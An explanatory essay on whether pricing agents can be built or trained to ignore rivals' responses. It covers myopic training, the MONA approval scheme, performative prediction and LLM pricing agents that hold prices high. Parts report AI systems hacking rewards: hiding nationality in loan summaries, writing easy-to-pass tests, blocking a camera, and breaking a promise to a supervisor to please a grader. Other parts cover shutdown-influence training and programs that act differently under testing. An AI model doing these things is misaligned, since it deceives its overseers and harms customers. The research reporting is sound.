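Kenton and colleagues found that an incentive can remain even when the diagram has no path for it. Earlier researchers had proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that it would gain nothing by changing the real user's opinions. The diagram seemed to show that this was safe. But developers usually build such a model from past clicks, which already reflect how people changed in response to recommendations. If people responded differently, the model would predict different clicks, and the recommender would learn a different policy. The recommender is therefore still adapting to its influence on people.

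The same thing could happen with prices. Suppose a rival has always matched seller 1's price within minutes. In its records, seller 1 sells 12 − p units at price p, because the rival's price moved with its own. A program that fits a demand curve to these records will maximise p(12 − p) and charge 6. Its model contains no rival, so LCDT has no link to cut, even though the demand curve includes the rival's response. To avoid this, the designer would have to estimate demand with the rival's price as a separate variable. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the diagrams are reliable only when there are no such hidden dependencies between the workings of the parts that aren't decisions.

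### Has anyone built one?

No published learned system appears to use LCDT. For a seller that knows its demand, the rule would take a few lines of code, since the program only has to fix an estimate of the rival's price and charge the best response to it. The rule is harder to apply to systems that learn their own models, because somebody has to find the agents in the model and make sure that the final choice uses the altered diagram. The simulated recommender is the closest to a working example, but its designers picked by hand the part of the world that it protects.

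Training can change which decision theory a language model endorses. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that training Kimi K2.6 on games against a copy of itself made it 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as correct. By contrast, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in all 100 trials. An agent following functional decision theory chooses as if its choice also settled what any copy or accurate prediction of it will do. It therefore considers more kinds of influence on others than an agent following causal decision theory, while an LCDT agent considers fewer. The models' choices may not match the theories they say they prefer.

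The evidence about behaviour is better for a related kind of indifference, which concerns when an agent is shut down. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* describes DReST, a reward scheme intended to make agents useful without giving them a reason to influence that timing. The researchers tested the trained language models in new situations where they could pay to influence it. The average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Paying was the most likely choice on more than half the prompts before training and on almost none afterwards. The training still left a substantial chance that the model would pay, whereas an explicit cut would remove the incentive completely from the calculation it applies to.

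## Does training on immediate reward produce an agent that ignores responses?

LCDT requires an engineer to write the cut into the agent's calculation. A developer might instead try to get the same result by training an agent only on each action's immediate reward. This training uses a discount factor of zero, so the next period's profit doesn't count, and the agent seems to have no reason to plan for others' responses.

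*Open Problems in Myopia*, an essay that Hubinger co-wrote, distinguishes this myopic training from myopic cognition, which is about how the trained agent reasons. It uses "reward" for what the training process gives the agent and "utility" for what the agent tries to maximise. Training may fail to produce the intended reasoning because it rewards only behaviour. Two programs that both charge 4 earn the same reward, even if one does so because it treats its rival's price as fixed and the other because its developers would replace it if it charged more.

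### Refitting to the latest price

In the most hopeful case, the agent ignores responses without any special design or instruction to do so. Suppose both sellers in the running example start at 6, and every night each switches to the best response to the price its rival charged that day. Both prices drop to 4.5 and then approach 4, much as they did when the sellers took turns, with each update removing three-quarters of the remaining distance. Each program treats the latest data as fixed, although its own earlier price helped to produce them.

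Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this process in general. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss, or error, on a data point z. A model is *stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that its own use produces:

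θ_stable minimises E[ℓ(z; θ′)] over all θ′, with z drawn from D(θ_stable).

A model is *optimal* if it has the lowest average loss when the data change along with the model:

θ_optimal minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over all θ, with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is stable if retraining it on its own data returns the same model. The data stay fixed when models are compared, just as the other agents' behaviour stays fixed when an agent chooses a best response.

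Suppose seller 2 uses the follower software that always charges (12 + p₁)/4. Seller 1's "model" is its price, its loss is the negative of its profit, and its data are seller 2's prices. The stable price is 4, and the optimal price is about 4.29, which seller 1 chose earlier when it anticipated the software's response. Perdomo and colleagues point out that when one party commits first and the others respond, the optimal model is the first mover's best choice. A seller that keeps refitting ends up charging 4, the same price as a seller that ignores responses, and earns 32 instead of 32.14.

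Refitting doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it reaches a single stable model if εβ/γ < 1, where ε is how far the data can move when the model moves by one unit, β is how fast the slope of the loss can change, and γ is how sharply the loss curves at a minimum. Against the follower software, ε is 1/4 and both β and γ are 4, so εβ/γ is 1/4, well below 1. The condition can fail when the world responds more abruptly. In one example, a model predicts an outcome that is 0 if the prediction is at least a half and 1 if it is lower, so retraining alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1 forever.

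Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this problem by letting the learner randomise. Their result covers "no-regret" learners, whose average regret shrinks towards zero. Regret is how much better a learner would have done on the same data with one fixed alternative. If a no-regret learner picks at random among all the models it has used so far, the mixture becomes stable however the world responds to each model. In the alternating example, refitting to all past outcomes instead of only the latest one brings the predictions closer and closer to a half. The proof also works for several learners at once.

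With several learners, however, a stable outcome need not be a Nash equilibrium. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner et al., 2022) distinguishes the two and shows that repeated retraining finds the stable outcome under mild assumptions. In its framework, a learner at a Nash equilibrium accounts for how its own model changes its data. The two outcomes are the same for sellers that set prices simultaneously, because seller 1 only has to learn seller 2's price, which seller 1's current price cannot affect.

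### Responses that arrive before the reward

The retraining calculation assumes that each seller knows how many units it would sell at any pair of prices. A program that learns only from its own profits lacks this information. Suppose seller 1's program tries various prices, records each day's profit, and settles on the price with the highest average, giving no weight to profits on later days. If seller 2's follower software changes its price within minutes, seller 1 still earns almost all of the day's profit after the response, so its program learns to charge 4.29. If seller 2 instead matches every price within minutes, the program learns to charge 6, the same price as the program that fitted a demand curve to its past sales.

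A short horizon therefore excludes only the responses that arrive after the reward. The developer could reward the program every few seconds instead of every day, but too few customers would buy in that time for the program to learn much. The period would also have to get shorter as rivals' software got faster.

### An outer loop can restore the incentive

Even slow responses can affect what an agent learns. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied algorithms that change their own future inputs, such as a news recommender that changes what its readers like. They call an incentive to do this "hidden" if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist. Myopic training is supposed to keep the incentive hidden, and they built small tests to see whether it does.

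In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's by 1. An agent that maximizes only its immediate reward should therefore always defect, even though constant defection yields −0.5 per round and constant cooperation yields 0.

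A simple learner with a discount factor of zero almost always defected. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The loop ranked learners only by their reward in the last round before each comparison, yet large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when comparisons were frequent.

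This happened even when the loop compared the learners after every round, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round. It therefore benefits from its earlier move and tends to survive the comparison.

A company creates an outer loop of its own whenever it tries several programs and keeps the most profitable. Suppose seller 2 always charges what seller 1 charged the day before, and both start at 6. If seller 1 uses a program that refits every night, it earns 40.5 on the first day, but its daily profit soon falls to about 32, and its total over 90 days is roughly 2,890. With a program that always charges 6, it earns 3,240. The company will keep the fixed-price program, even if nobody there understands why it did better.

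Q-learning, the trial-and-error method used in many pricing simulations, failed the test without any outer loop. Again with a discount factor of zero, it cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. A Q-learning program keeps an estimate of what each action earns. Because it usually repeats its last move, its estimate for cooperating comes mostly from rounds that followed cooperation, which earn 0, and its estimate for defecting mostly from rounds that followed defection, which earn −0.5.

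Two pricing programs could make a similar mistake if one tends to charge a high price when the other does. This may be why, in the simulations by Conjeaud and colleagues, programs that received no price data could still drift towards higher prices together.

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner arrives next. In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without an outer loop, but cooperation still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and a comparison after every round.

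Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made predictions more accurate but also made readers' interests change faster and further. When learners of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training caused extra change only among those that were right more than 60 per cent of the time. This suggests that stronger learners are more likely to find incentives to change readers' interests. Using context swapping for pricing would require many similar markets that do not affect one another, and each program would have to leave a market before its rivals responded.

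### Reasoning about copies

A more capable agent might reach the same result by reasoning. *Open Problems in Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 now but reduces its reward in the next episode by 10. A myopic agent should press it. But suppose the agent knows that its predecessors reasoned exactly as it does. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, and it gets 0. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and it gets 1 − 10 = −9. So it refrains, even though it gives no weight to future rewards.

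A discount factor of zero does not prevent superrationality, in which an agent expects others who reason the same way to make the same choice, and acts on that expectation. For example, two copies of one pricing program could both charge 6 in a single round. Under causal decision theory, this argument fails because an agent's action can't change what a predecessor did, but it holds under functional decision theory, which some language models prefer.

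An agent may also be unsure when it is acting. Suppose pressing the button gives it 1 but takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. If it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is already past step 1,000, it should refrain out of self-interest. In another of the essay's examples, there is a 50 per cent chance that the game will swap two selfish players' actions. Each player then expects the average of both players' rewards, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. A pricing program that served both shops without knowing which one it was pricing for would similarly maximise their average profit and charge 6.

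Myopia also leaves the agent's goal open. An agent could myopically pursue the goal of not pressing the button, or of doing well in training. Any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal. The essay calls the goal of doing well in training unlikely in practice because it seems more complicated than most reasonable training objectives. It suggests, among other things, a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, under which an agent always defects against copies of itself, never doubts which agent it is, and never changes itself into a cleverer kind of agent. LCDT has much in common with this idea. These arguments show that a zero discount factor doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but they don't show how often trained systems reason this way.

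### Learning when others know the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, gives a mathematical answer for value-based learners, a common class that includes Q-learning programs. These learners estimate the value of each action and favour the actions with the highest estimates. The paper examines how they behave when rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as on the action it takes. For example, human drivers may cut in front of a self-driving car because they know cars of that type are careful, whatever this particular car is about to do.

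The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box worth 5. A predictor that knows the agent's policy puts 10 in the opaque box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. Under any given policy, taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking only the opaque one. But an agent that always takes only the opaque box gets 10, while an agent that always takes both gets 5.

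Bell and colleagues consider learners that form accurate estimates and eventually choose only the actions with the highest estimates. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that its every action is the best available given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the learner can therefore settle only on always taking both boxes. Ratifiable policies resemble stable models because each is the best choice in the circumstances it creates.

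Suppose seller 2 knows seller 1's policy and charges the best response to seller 1's average price, but can't see today's price. If seller 1 is a value-based learner and its policy converges, it will charge 4, even though a policy of charging 4.29 would earn more. If seller 2 can see today's price and responds within minutes, the same learner will charge 4.29. The learner ignores the effect of being predicted but still accounts for responses to the price it charges.

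In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller chooses between two cities and dies if Death has predicted the choice. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the higher estimated value cannot do this, so it never settles on a policy. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which even learners that randomise more smoothly almost surely fail to settle.

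The Q-learning programs that cooperated in Krueger and colleagues' test do not contradict the theorem, because they never stopped exploring and their value estimates for the two actions stayed almost equal.

### Replacing foresight with approval

Many useful tasks require planning, which purely myopic training does not reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, offer a compromise, developed at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the agent maximises

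rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ reflects an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to judge the action without seeing its actual consequences. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to prepare a trick that only pays off at a later step.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but easy to pass, and its code did badly on better tests that it had not seen. The MONA version earned less reward in training but wrote better code.

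In the second, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. In one case, it described identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did not do this and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

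The third environment is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole but can earn more reward by blocking a camera and then pushing in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original team's published data, that ordinary training led to the camera-blocking strategy in 91.5 per cent of cases. MONA never led to it and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent of cases.

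Those figures assume an ideal overseer. Heath also tried overseers that had to learn what to approve of. In the best run, the agent never used the trick but did what it was supposed to do only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath mostly ran each version once and trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agent may have learned too little to use the trick.

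MONA still gives the agent a reason to anticipate its overseer's response. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to control later states and rewards, but leaves an incentive to control the overseer's current approval. For example, the agent could gain by convincing a human rater that an action will turn out well. They also acknowledge that MONA can't prevent sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, because a single sycophantic reply is enough to earn the reward.

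A variation on the loan experiment shows how this can happen with another AI system. The researchers gave the agent's summary to a separate model that made the loan decision, and rewarded the agent according to that decision instead of an overseer's judgement of the summary. The second model did not learn during the experiment. The agent still optimised only one step, but it learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary because this influenced the second model's decision.

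A pricing program trained with MONA would depend on its overseer in the same way. A manager who expects the rival to match any price would most approve of a price of 6, while one who assumes the rival will stay at 6 would prefer 4.5. MONA would train the program to follow either manager, so it could produce an agent that never looks ahead but still charges a price its manager chose by anticipating the rival's response.

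### Learning what the grader rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning can also make a language model more sensitive to whoever or whatever scores its answers. This is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a model that optimizes for its grader's approval then behaves the same as one that follows the developers' wishes.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two in versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training and were saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks by any means and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

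The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if its documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9 per cent if they described one that rewards honesty. For the early version, the rates were 40 and 24 per cent.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders or a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less when those other authorities conflicted with each other. Results were mixed on two of the four main evaluations.

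The researchers also tested models that others had trained to exploit flaws in their graders. On one coding choice, this training increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

A shorter horizon would not remove the incentive seen in the o3 run, although that run did not test myopic training. The model gains by predicting how the grader will score its current answer, because that score is the reward. The results also make the goal of doing well in training seem less far-fetched than *Open Problems in Myopia* suggested, but sensitivity to a grader doesn't prove that a model has this goal.

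### What a short horizon leaves out

Training has produced agents that ignore delayed rewards, at least in small environments with no outer loop that reintroduces those rewards. Value-based learners that settle on a policy also ignore the effect of being predicted. But a short horizon has not made agents ignore responses that arrive before the reward, and the experiments provide little evidence about whether the agents' internal reasoning is myopic.

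A developer of pricing software could handle fast responses by training the program on a path-specific objective instead of its actual profit. But this method can't make an agent ignore its overseer when the agent is learning to get the overseer's approval.

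## Can language-model agents be instructed or penalised into ignoring their rivals?

A shop that uses a language model to set its prices usually gives it a few sentences of instruction, called a prompt, instead of training it. The model starts pricing at once. Ordinary learning programs begin with no knowledge of markets. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that programs learning only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle near the competitive price. A language model has already been trained on text about cartels and price wars, and may draw on this without being asked. An owner can tell it in plain English to ignore rivals, but if it does not comply, the owner cannot remove the behaviour by deleting a line of code.

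### What the agents do when nobody restrains them

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each seller had a cost of 1 per unit, and seller 1 sold

q₁ = 100e^(8 − 4p₁) / (e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂) + 1)

units. The competitive benchmark in this market is 1.47, and the price that maximises joint profit is 1.92. The agents did not know the formula and could not communicate. They saw both sellers' past prices, their own sales and profits, and notes they had written to themselves.

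The researchers compared two prompts, both instructing the agent to maximise long-run profit. The "profit prompt" added that it should do nothing to undermine profitability. The "undercutting prompt" encouraged risky experiments and stated that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales volume. Neither mentioned retaliation or coordination. Across 21 runs per prompt, the average price was 1.69 with the undercutting prompt. Prices were higher with the profit prompt, sometimes above 1.92.

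To find out whether the agents feared a price war, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding one. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both changes also erased the agent's other notes, but this can't explain their opposite effects. So an expected response did influence the price. It is less clear how much of the high price it explains, because each test changed one agent's notes for one period, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original notes mentioned a price war.

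The GPT-4 results date from the winter of 2023–24, but newer models behave similarly. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the profit prompt, and its average price was 1.79, about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive benchmark to the joint-profit price.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested four companies' cheapest models in markets with four sellers, with reasoning set to a minimum. When all the sellers in a market used the same company's model, Claude agents captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available from charging the joint-profit price, Gemini agents 72 per cent and DeepSeek agents 24 per cent. GPT agents captured none, because their prices drifted above even the joint-profit level.

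Lee's results also suggest that fear of retaliation may not be the only reason agents hold prices high. One seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at the joint-profit price of 2.05 would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Yet in settled mixed markets, Gemini agents answered a new undercut with a cut of their own only about one time in five. Some agents may repeat a price because it has worked before. An order to ignore rivals' responses would not change what such an agent charges, because it isn't anticipating any.

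### Instructions

Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price was 1.685, almost exactly the same as with the undercutting prompt. The agents were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars in their notes, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future. The instruction was also weak, because a seller with any discount factor below 1 prefers earlier profit, and in the two-seller example a discount factor of 0.53 is enough to keep the price at 6.

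Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, instead put a numerical discount factor in the prompt. They tested a version of DeepSeek-R1 in the same market, with ten runs per condition. Pairs of agents with a discount factor of 0.95 settled at an average price of 1.80, while pairs with a factor of 0 settled at 1.47, the competitive benchmark.

This is the clearest case of an instruction working, although the instruction was not quite to ignore responses. It worked because the agents set their prices simultaneously. As with myopic training, an agent would still have reason to anticipate a rival that responded within the same period. The instruction also worked less well when only one seller received it. An agent with a discount factor of 0 and one with 0.95 settled at an average price of 1.62.

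Written prohibitions have had mixed results. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of agents that chose how much of several products to sell and could collude by dividing the products between them. Adding a written anti-collusion rule to the prompt produced no reliable improvement over 90 runs. But Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. The difference could come from the market, the wording or the model. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, it answered that it would not help them collude with other sellers, but asking a model beforehand is no substitute for testing it.

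A rule against collusion also leaves the agent to decide what counts as collusion. An instruction closer to Breyer's hypothetical order would be "choose your price as if your competitor's next price will be the same whatever you do". Fish and colleagues did not test a prompt with this instruction.

### Hiding rivals' prices

Keppo and colleagues also hid the rival's past prices from one of two patient agents. The average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58, which is still 7 per cent above the competitive benchmark. Their explanation is that the agent that could still see everything risks less by cutting its price, because its rival may not detect the cut.

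Suppose that in the two-seller example the rival notices a cut with probability ρ, and punishes it permanently if it does. Staying at 6 is then worthwhile if

δ ≥ 4.5/(4.5 + 4ρ).

If the rival always notices a price cut, the threshold is 0.53, as before. If it notices one cut in ten, the threshold rises to 0.92. Hiding the data makes the high price harder to sustain, but the seller still does the same calculation, with a smaller expected response.

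Bichler and colleagues changed more of the design, using a market where sellers offered identical products and the cheapest took all the customers. Agents that saw the full history, including the rival's prices, and chose a new price every period could keep prices high. In another design, agents received a summary of how their own prices had performed. Every 25 periods they assigned probabilities to possible prices, and a program used these to draw the price for each period. When two such agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive level.

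The researchers largely explained this behaviour with a simple search rule. It keeps most of its previous probabilities, shifts weight towards prices that have recently been profitable, and tries only a few higher prices. The rule contains no forecast of how a rival will respond. This is perhaps the best evidence that a language-model agent can be set up to price without anticipating responses, although a rule that matches an agent's behaviour may not match its reasoning. It is also unclear which part of the design matters, because the history, the form of the answer and the timing all changed together.

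The effect also depends on the competitor. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that could see its rival's prices with one that could not. The first set a high price, and the second learned from its own profits to charge slightly less. Both prices could stay above cost, even though the second agent never saw its rival's price.

### Retraining the model

A developer can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes two versions of GPT-4o, each fine-tuned on 400 examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. The "rational" version learned to maximise its own payoff. The "moral" version learned to give equal weight to its own payoff and to the payoff it would get if the other player acted the same way. The researchers then tested both versions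 in the market that Fish and colleagues used, running each prompt three times.

| Version of GPT-4o | Average price, profit prompt | Average price, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Rational | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Fine-tuning lowered prices, but the rational examples do not teach a model to ignore responses. In one, the first player expects the second to cooperate 28 per cent of the time after a move left and 11 per cent after a move right. It uses these expectations to value left at 47.16 and right at 43.72, so it goes left.

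The moral version's low prices are even harder to explain by what it was supposed to learn. In the two-seller example, sellers with these moral preferences would charge 4.8 in a single round, the same as sellers with a conjectured response of 0.5, because each partly assumes that its rival will do as it does. Customers are not players, so this kind of morality favours higher prices. Yet the moral version charged less than the self-interested one, which suggests that training affected its pricing in some other way. A more direct test would be to fine-tune a model on examples that compare different prices while holding the rival's price fixed.

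### A simulated regulator

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared three interventions on DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, using the market and prompts from Fish and colleagues. One added a prompt warning that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties. Another reduced the profits of agents that kept their prices high. The last added a third seller that chose its price at random between about 1.43 and 1.52. Garra ran each combination of intervention and prompt seven times and averaged the prices over the final 50 periods.

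| Intervention | Price, profit prompt | Price, undercutting prompt | Competitive benchmark | Profit-prompt runs above benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.39 | 0 of 7 |

The penalty draws on a 2005 model by Joseph Harrington of how a cartel sets prices when the authorities may catch it. In that model, a fixed fine does not change the price the cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge do. Garra's regulator first measures how far the average price has moved from the competitive benchmark (z = 0) towards the joint-profit price (z = 1). From period 25 onwards, the probability of detection is

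φ = 0.02 + 0.8 × max(0, z̄ − 0.2) + 0.5 × (any increase in z since the last period),

up to a maximum of 1, where z̄ is the average of z over the last 25 periods. Each seller also builds up a damages account X. Every period, the account keeps 90 per cent of its previous value and adds 15 per cent of the new overcharge, which is the amount by which the seller's price exceeds 1.47, multiplied by its sales. The regulator then subtracts φX from the seller's profit. It takes this expected amount every period instead of imposing occasional large fines.

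If both sellers stay at the joint-profit price, each earns 33.8 before the penalty and about 17.4 after it, less than the 22.3 it would earn at the competitive benchmark. But a steady common price of about 1.65 would leave each seller about 26.9 after the penalty, so competition is still not the most profitable outcome. The agents with the profit prompt ended up at 1.51, well below that price, so they did not find the best way to coordinate under the rule.

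The penalised agents' prices stayed close to the competitive benchmark after an early adjustment, and the penalty took an average of 4.7 per cent of their profit in the final 50 periods. Garra left the penalty in place throughout, so the experiment does not show whether prices would have stayed low without it. An agent that has learned only that high prices are less profitable could later learn that they are more profitable.

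The evidence has other limits. With the undercutting prompt, prices were already below the benchmark, and they were slightly higher with either the warning or the penalty. Garra reports that the two prompts no longer differed to a statistically significant degree under the penalty, but a difference of 0.08 remained, and seven runs are too few to rule out a real difference. The reported significance tests compare the prompts with each other, not each intervention with the baseline.

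### Did the agents stop anticipating responses?

Garra's agents did not know about the penalty formula and saw only their reduced profits. A search of their notes found no clear sign that they had worked out a regulator existed. But they still wrote about their competitors, including about "stable coordination" around 1.47. Garra counted 670 sentences about price wars with the penalty and 1,610 without it, but these counts appear to cover 14 and 42 runs respectively. If so, the agents mentioned price wars more often with the penalty, about 48 times per run compared with 38. The penalty seems to have made high prices less attractive without making the agents think less about their rivals.

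With the random third seller, price-war sentences fell to about 11 per run. Garra also measured how closely each language-model seller's price followed the other's previous price. With the profit prompt, the estimated effect of a one-unit change in the other's previous price fell from 0.17 to 0.02 with the third seller, but rose to 0.43 with the penalty.

These estimates measure reactions, though, and an agent may react to its rivals while ignoring their anticipated responses. The prices don't show whether the agents ignored those responses either. In the market with the random seller, two sellers that ignored them and otherwise chose well would have charged about 1.39, but the agents charged less.

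### The regulator is another agent

A real company would know it might be penalised, and could adjust its prices to how it expects the regulator to behave. A company that understood Garra's formula would see that it could hold its average price steady at up to about 1.56 and face only the 2 per cent background risk of detection.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested penalties that the agents could know about in advance, by publishing a list of prohibited conduct and sanctions. One program looked for evidence of collusion in the market results, and another applied the sanctions. Severe collusion fell from 50 per cent of runs to 5.6 per cent. If the threat of sanctions caused this drop, the agents were choosing their output partly by anticipating an additional response, that of the enforcement system, and had not learned to ignore others' responses.

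A ban on anticipating anyone's response could undermine a penalty. A program that follows LCDT but aims to maximise both sellers' combined profit will charge 6 if it takes its rival's price of 6 as fixed. If it also treats the regulator as an agent, it will assume that its price cannot affect the regulator's decision, so the threat of a fine will not change what it charges. The designer would have to exempt the regulator from the ban. A path-specific objective could do this by excluding only the effects that run through the rival's price, so that the program would still take the fine into account.

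## How could anyone check that an agent ignores responses?

A seller that charges the competitive price may be ignoring its rival's responses, or it may be worried about a fine. The price is the same in both cases, so an examiner needs other evidence to tell them apart. How much they can learn depends on whether they have the agent's source code, a copy of the agent that they can run, or only a record of its prices and sales.

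### Reading the code

Joseph Harrington's 2018 proposal in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* relies on experts to examine a seller's program. An expert who reads the code will probably start with any rule that refers to rivals' prices. Such a rule doesn't prove that the program anticipates responses, because a program can react to a rival's price or forecast it without doing so. The expert has to check whether the program's forecast of the rival's price changes with the price it considers charging. Suppose a program calculates the profit from every price between 1 and 12 and charges the most profitable one. It is using anticipated responses if its forecast changes with each price it considers, but not if it forecasts the rival's price once, before the comparison begins, and treats that price as fixed.

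*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) describes a stricter form of inspection, in which a regulator could publish an exact specification and require every seller to prove that its program meets it. The rule that a forecast must not depend on the price under consideration would be fairly easy to write as a specification. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program behaves in a given way (Rice's theorem), but a seller could write its program so that the proof is simple.

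Inspection works less well for programs that learn. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, point out that inspection requires costly expert work, may expose trade secrets, and reveals little about how a neural network will behave. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that a Q-learning program's code will show no intent to collude, even if the program has learned to punish a rival. An expert would also need the training data, since a demand curve fitted to past sales can include a rival's responses even if it has no term for the rival.

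### Running a copy

An examiner who has a copy of the agent can change only how the rival responds and see whether the agent's price changes. Changing the rival's payoffs instead would test for strategic behaviour in Wright and Leyton-Brown's sense, and would also flag a seller that only forecasts what the rival will do.

Suppose the examiner runs two simulations of the two-seller market, both starting with each seller charging 6. In the first, the rival will stay at 6 whatever the agent does. In the second, the rival will immediately match any price change. The agent knows which rival it faces from a description or a record of past prices. An agent that treats the rival's price of 6 as fixed will open with 4.5 in both simulations, while one that anticipates responses will open with 4.5 in the first and 6 in the second.

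The examiner has to make sure that the agent's forecast is the same in both simulations, because a different forecast can change the price even if the agent ignores responses. For example, an LCDT agent whose prior gives equal chances to 4 and 6 would charge 4.5 against the fixed rival but 4.25 against the matching one, because it expects the matching rival to charge 5 on average. If the forecast is the same and the price still changes, the agent is not ignoring responses.

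A price that doesn't move is weaker evidence. If an examiner draws 300 situations at random and the price never moves, the examiner can be 95 per cent confident that it would move in fewer than about 1 per cent of such situations. That result doesn't cover situations the examiner would never have drawn. Hartline, Long and Zhang quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. They stress that pricing programs take in so much changing data that nobody can test more than a tiny share of the possibilities, and that real inputs may look quite different from simulated ones.

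A program might also behave differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this during emissions tests, and Hartline and colleagues warn that a pricing program could similarly hide the inputs on which it colludes.

### Measuring regret

An examiner who has only market records can judge a seller's choices by measuring regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned from a different choice if its rivals had behaved the same way. A seller that ignores responses also treats its rivals' behaviour as fixed, so if it otherwise chooses well, it should have almost no regret.

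In the two-seller example, let b be the best response to the rival's price. The seller's profit at price p is then

2b² − 2(p − b)²,

so its regret is 2(p − b)².

| Seller's price | Rival's price | Best response | Regret per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.125 | 0.28 |
| 4.29 | 4.07 | 4.02 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

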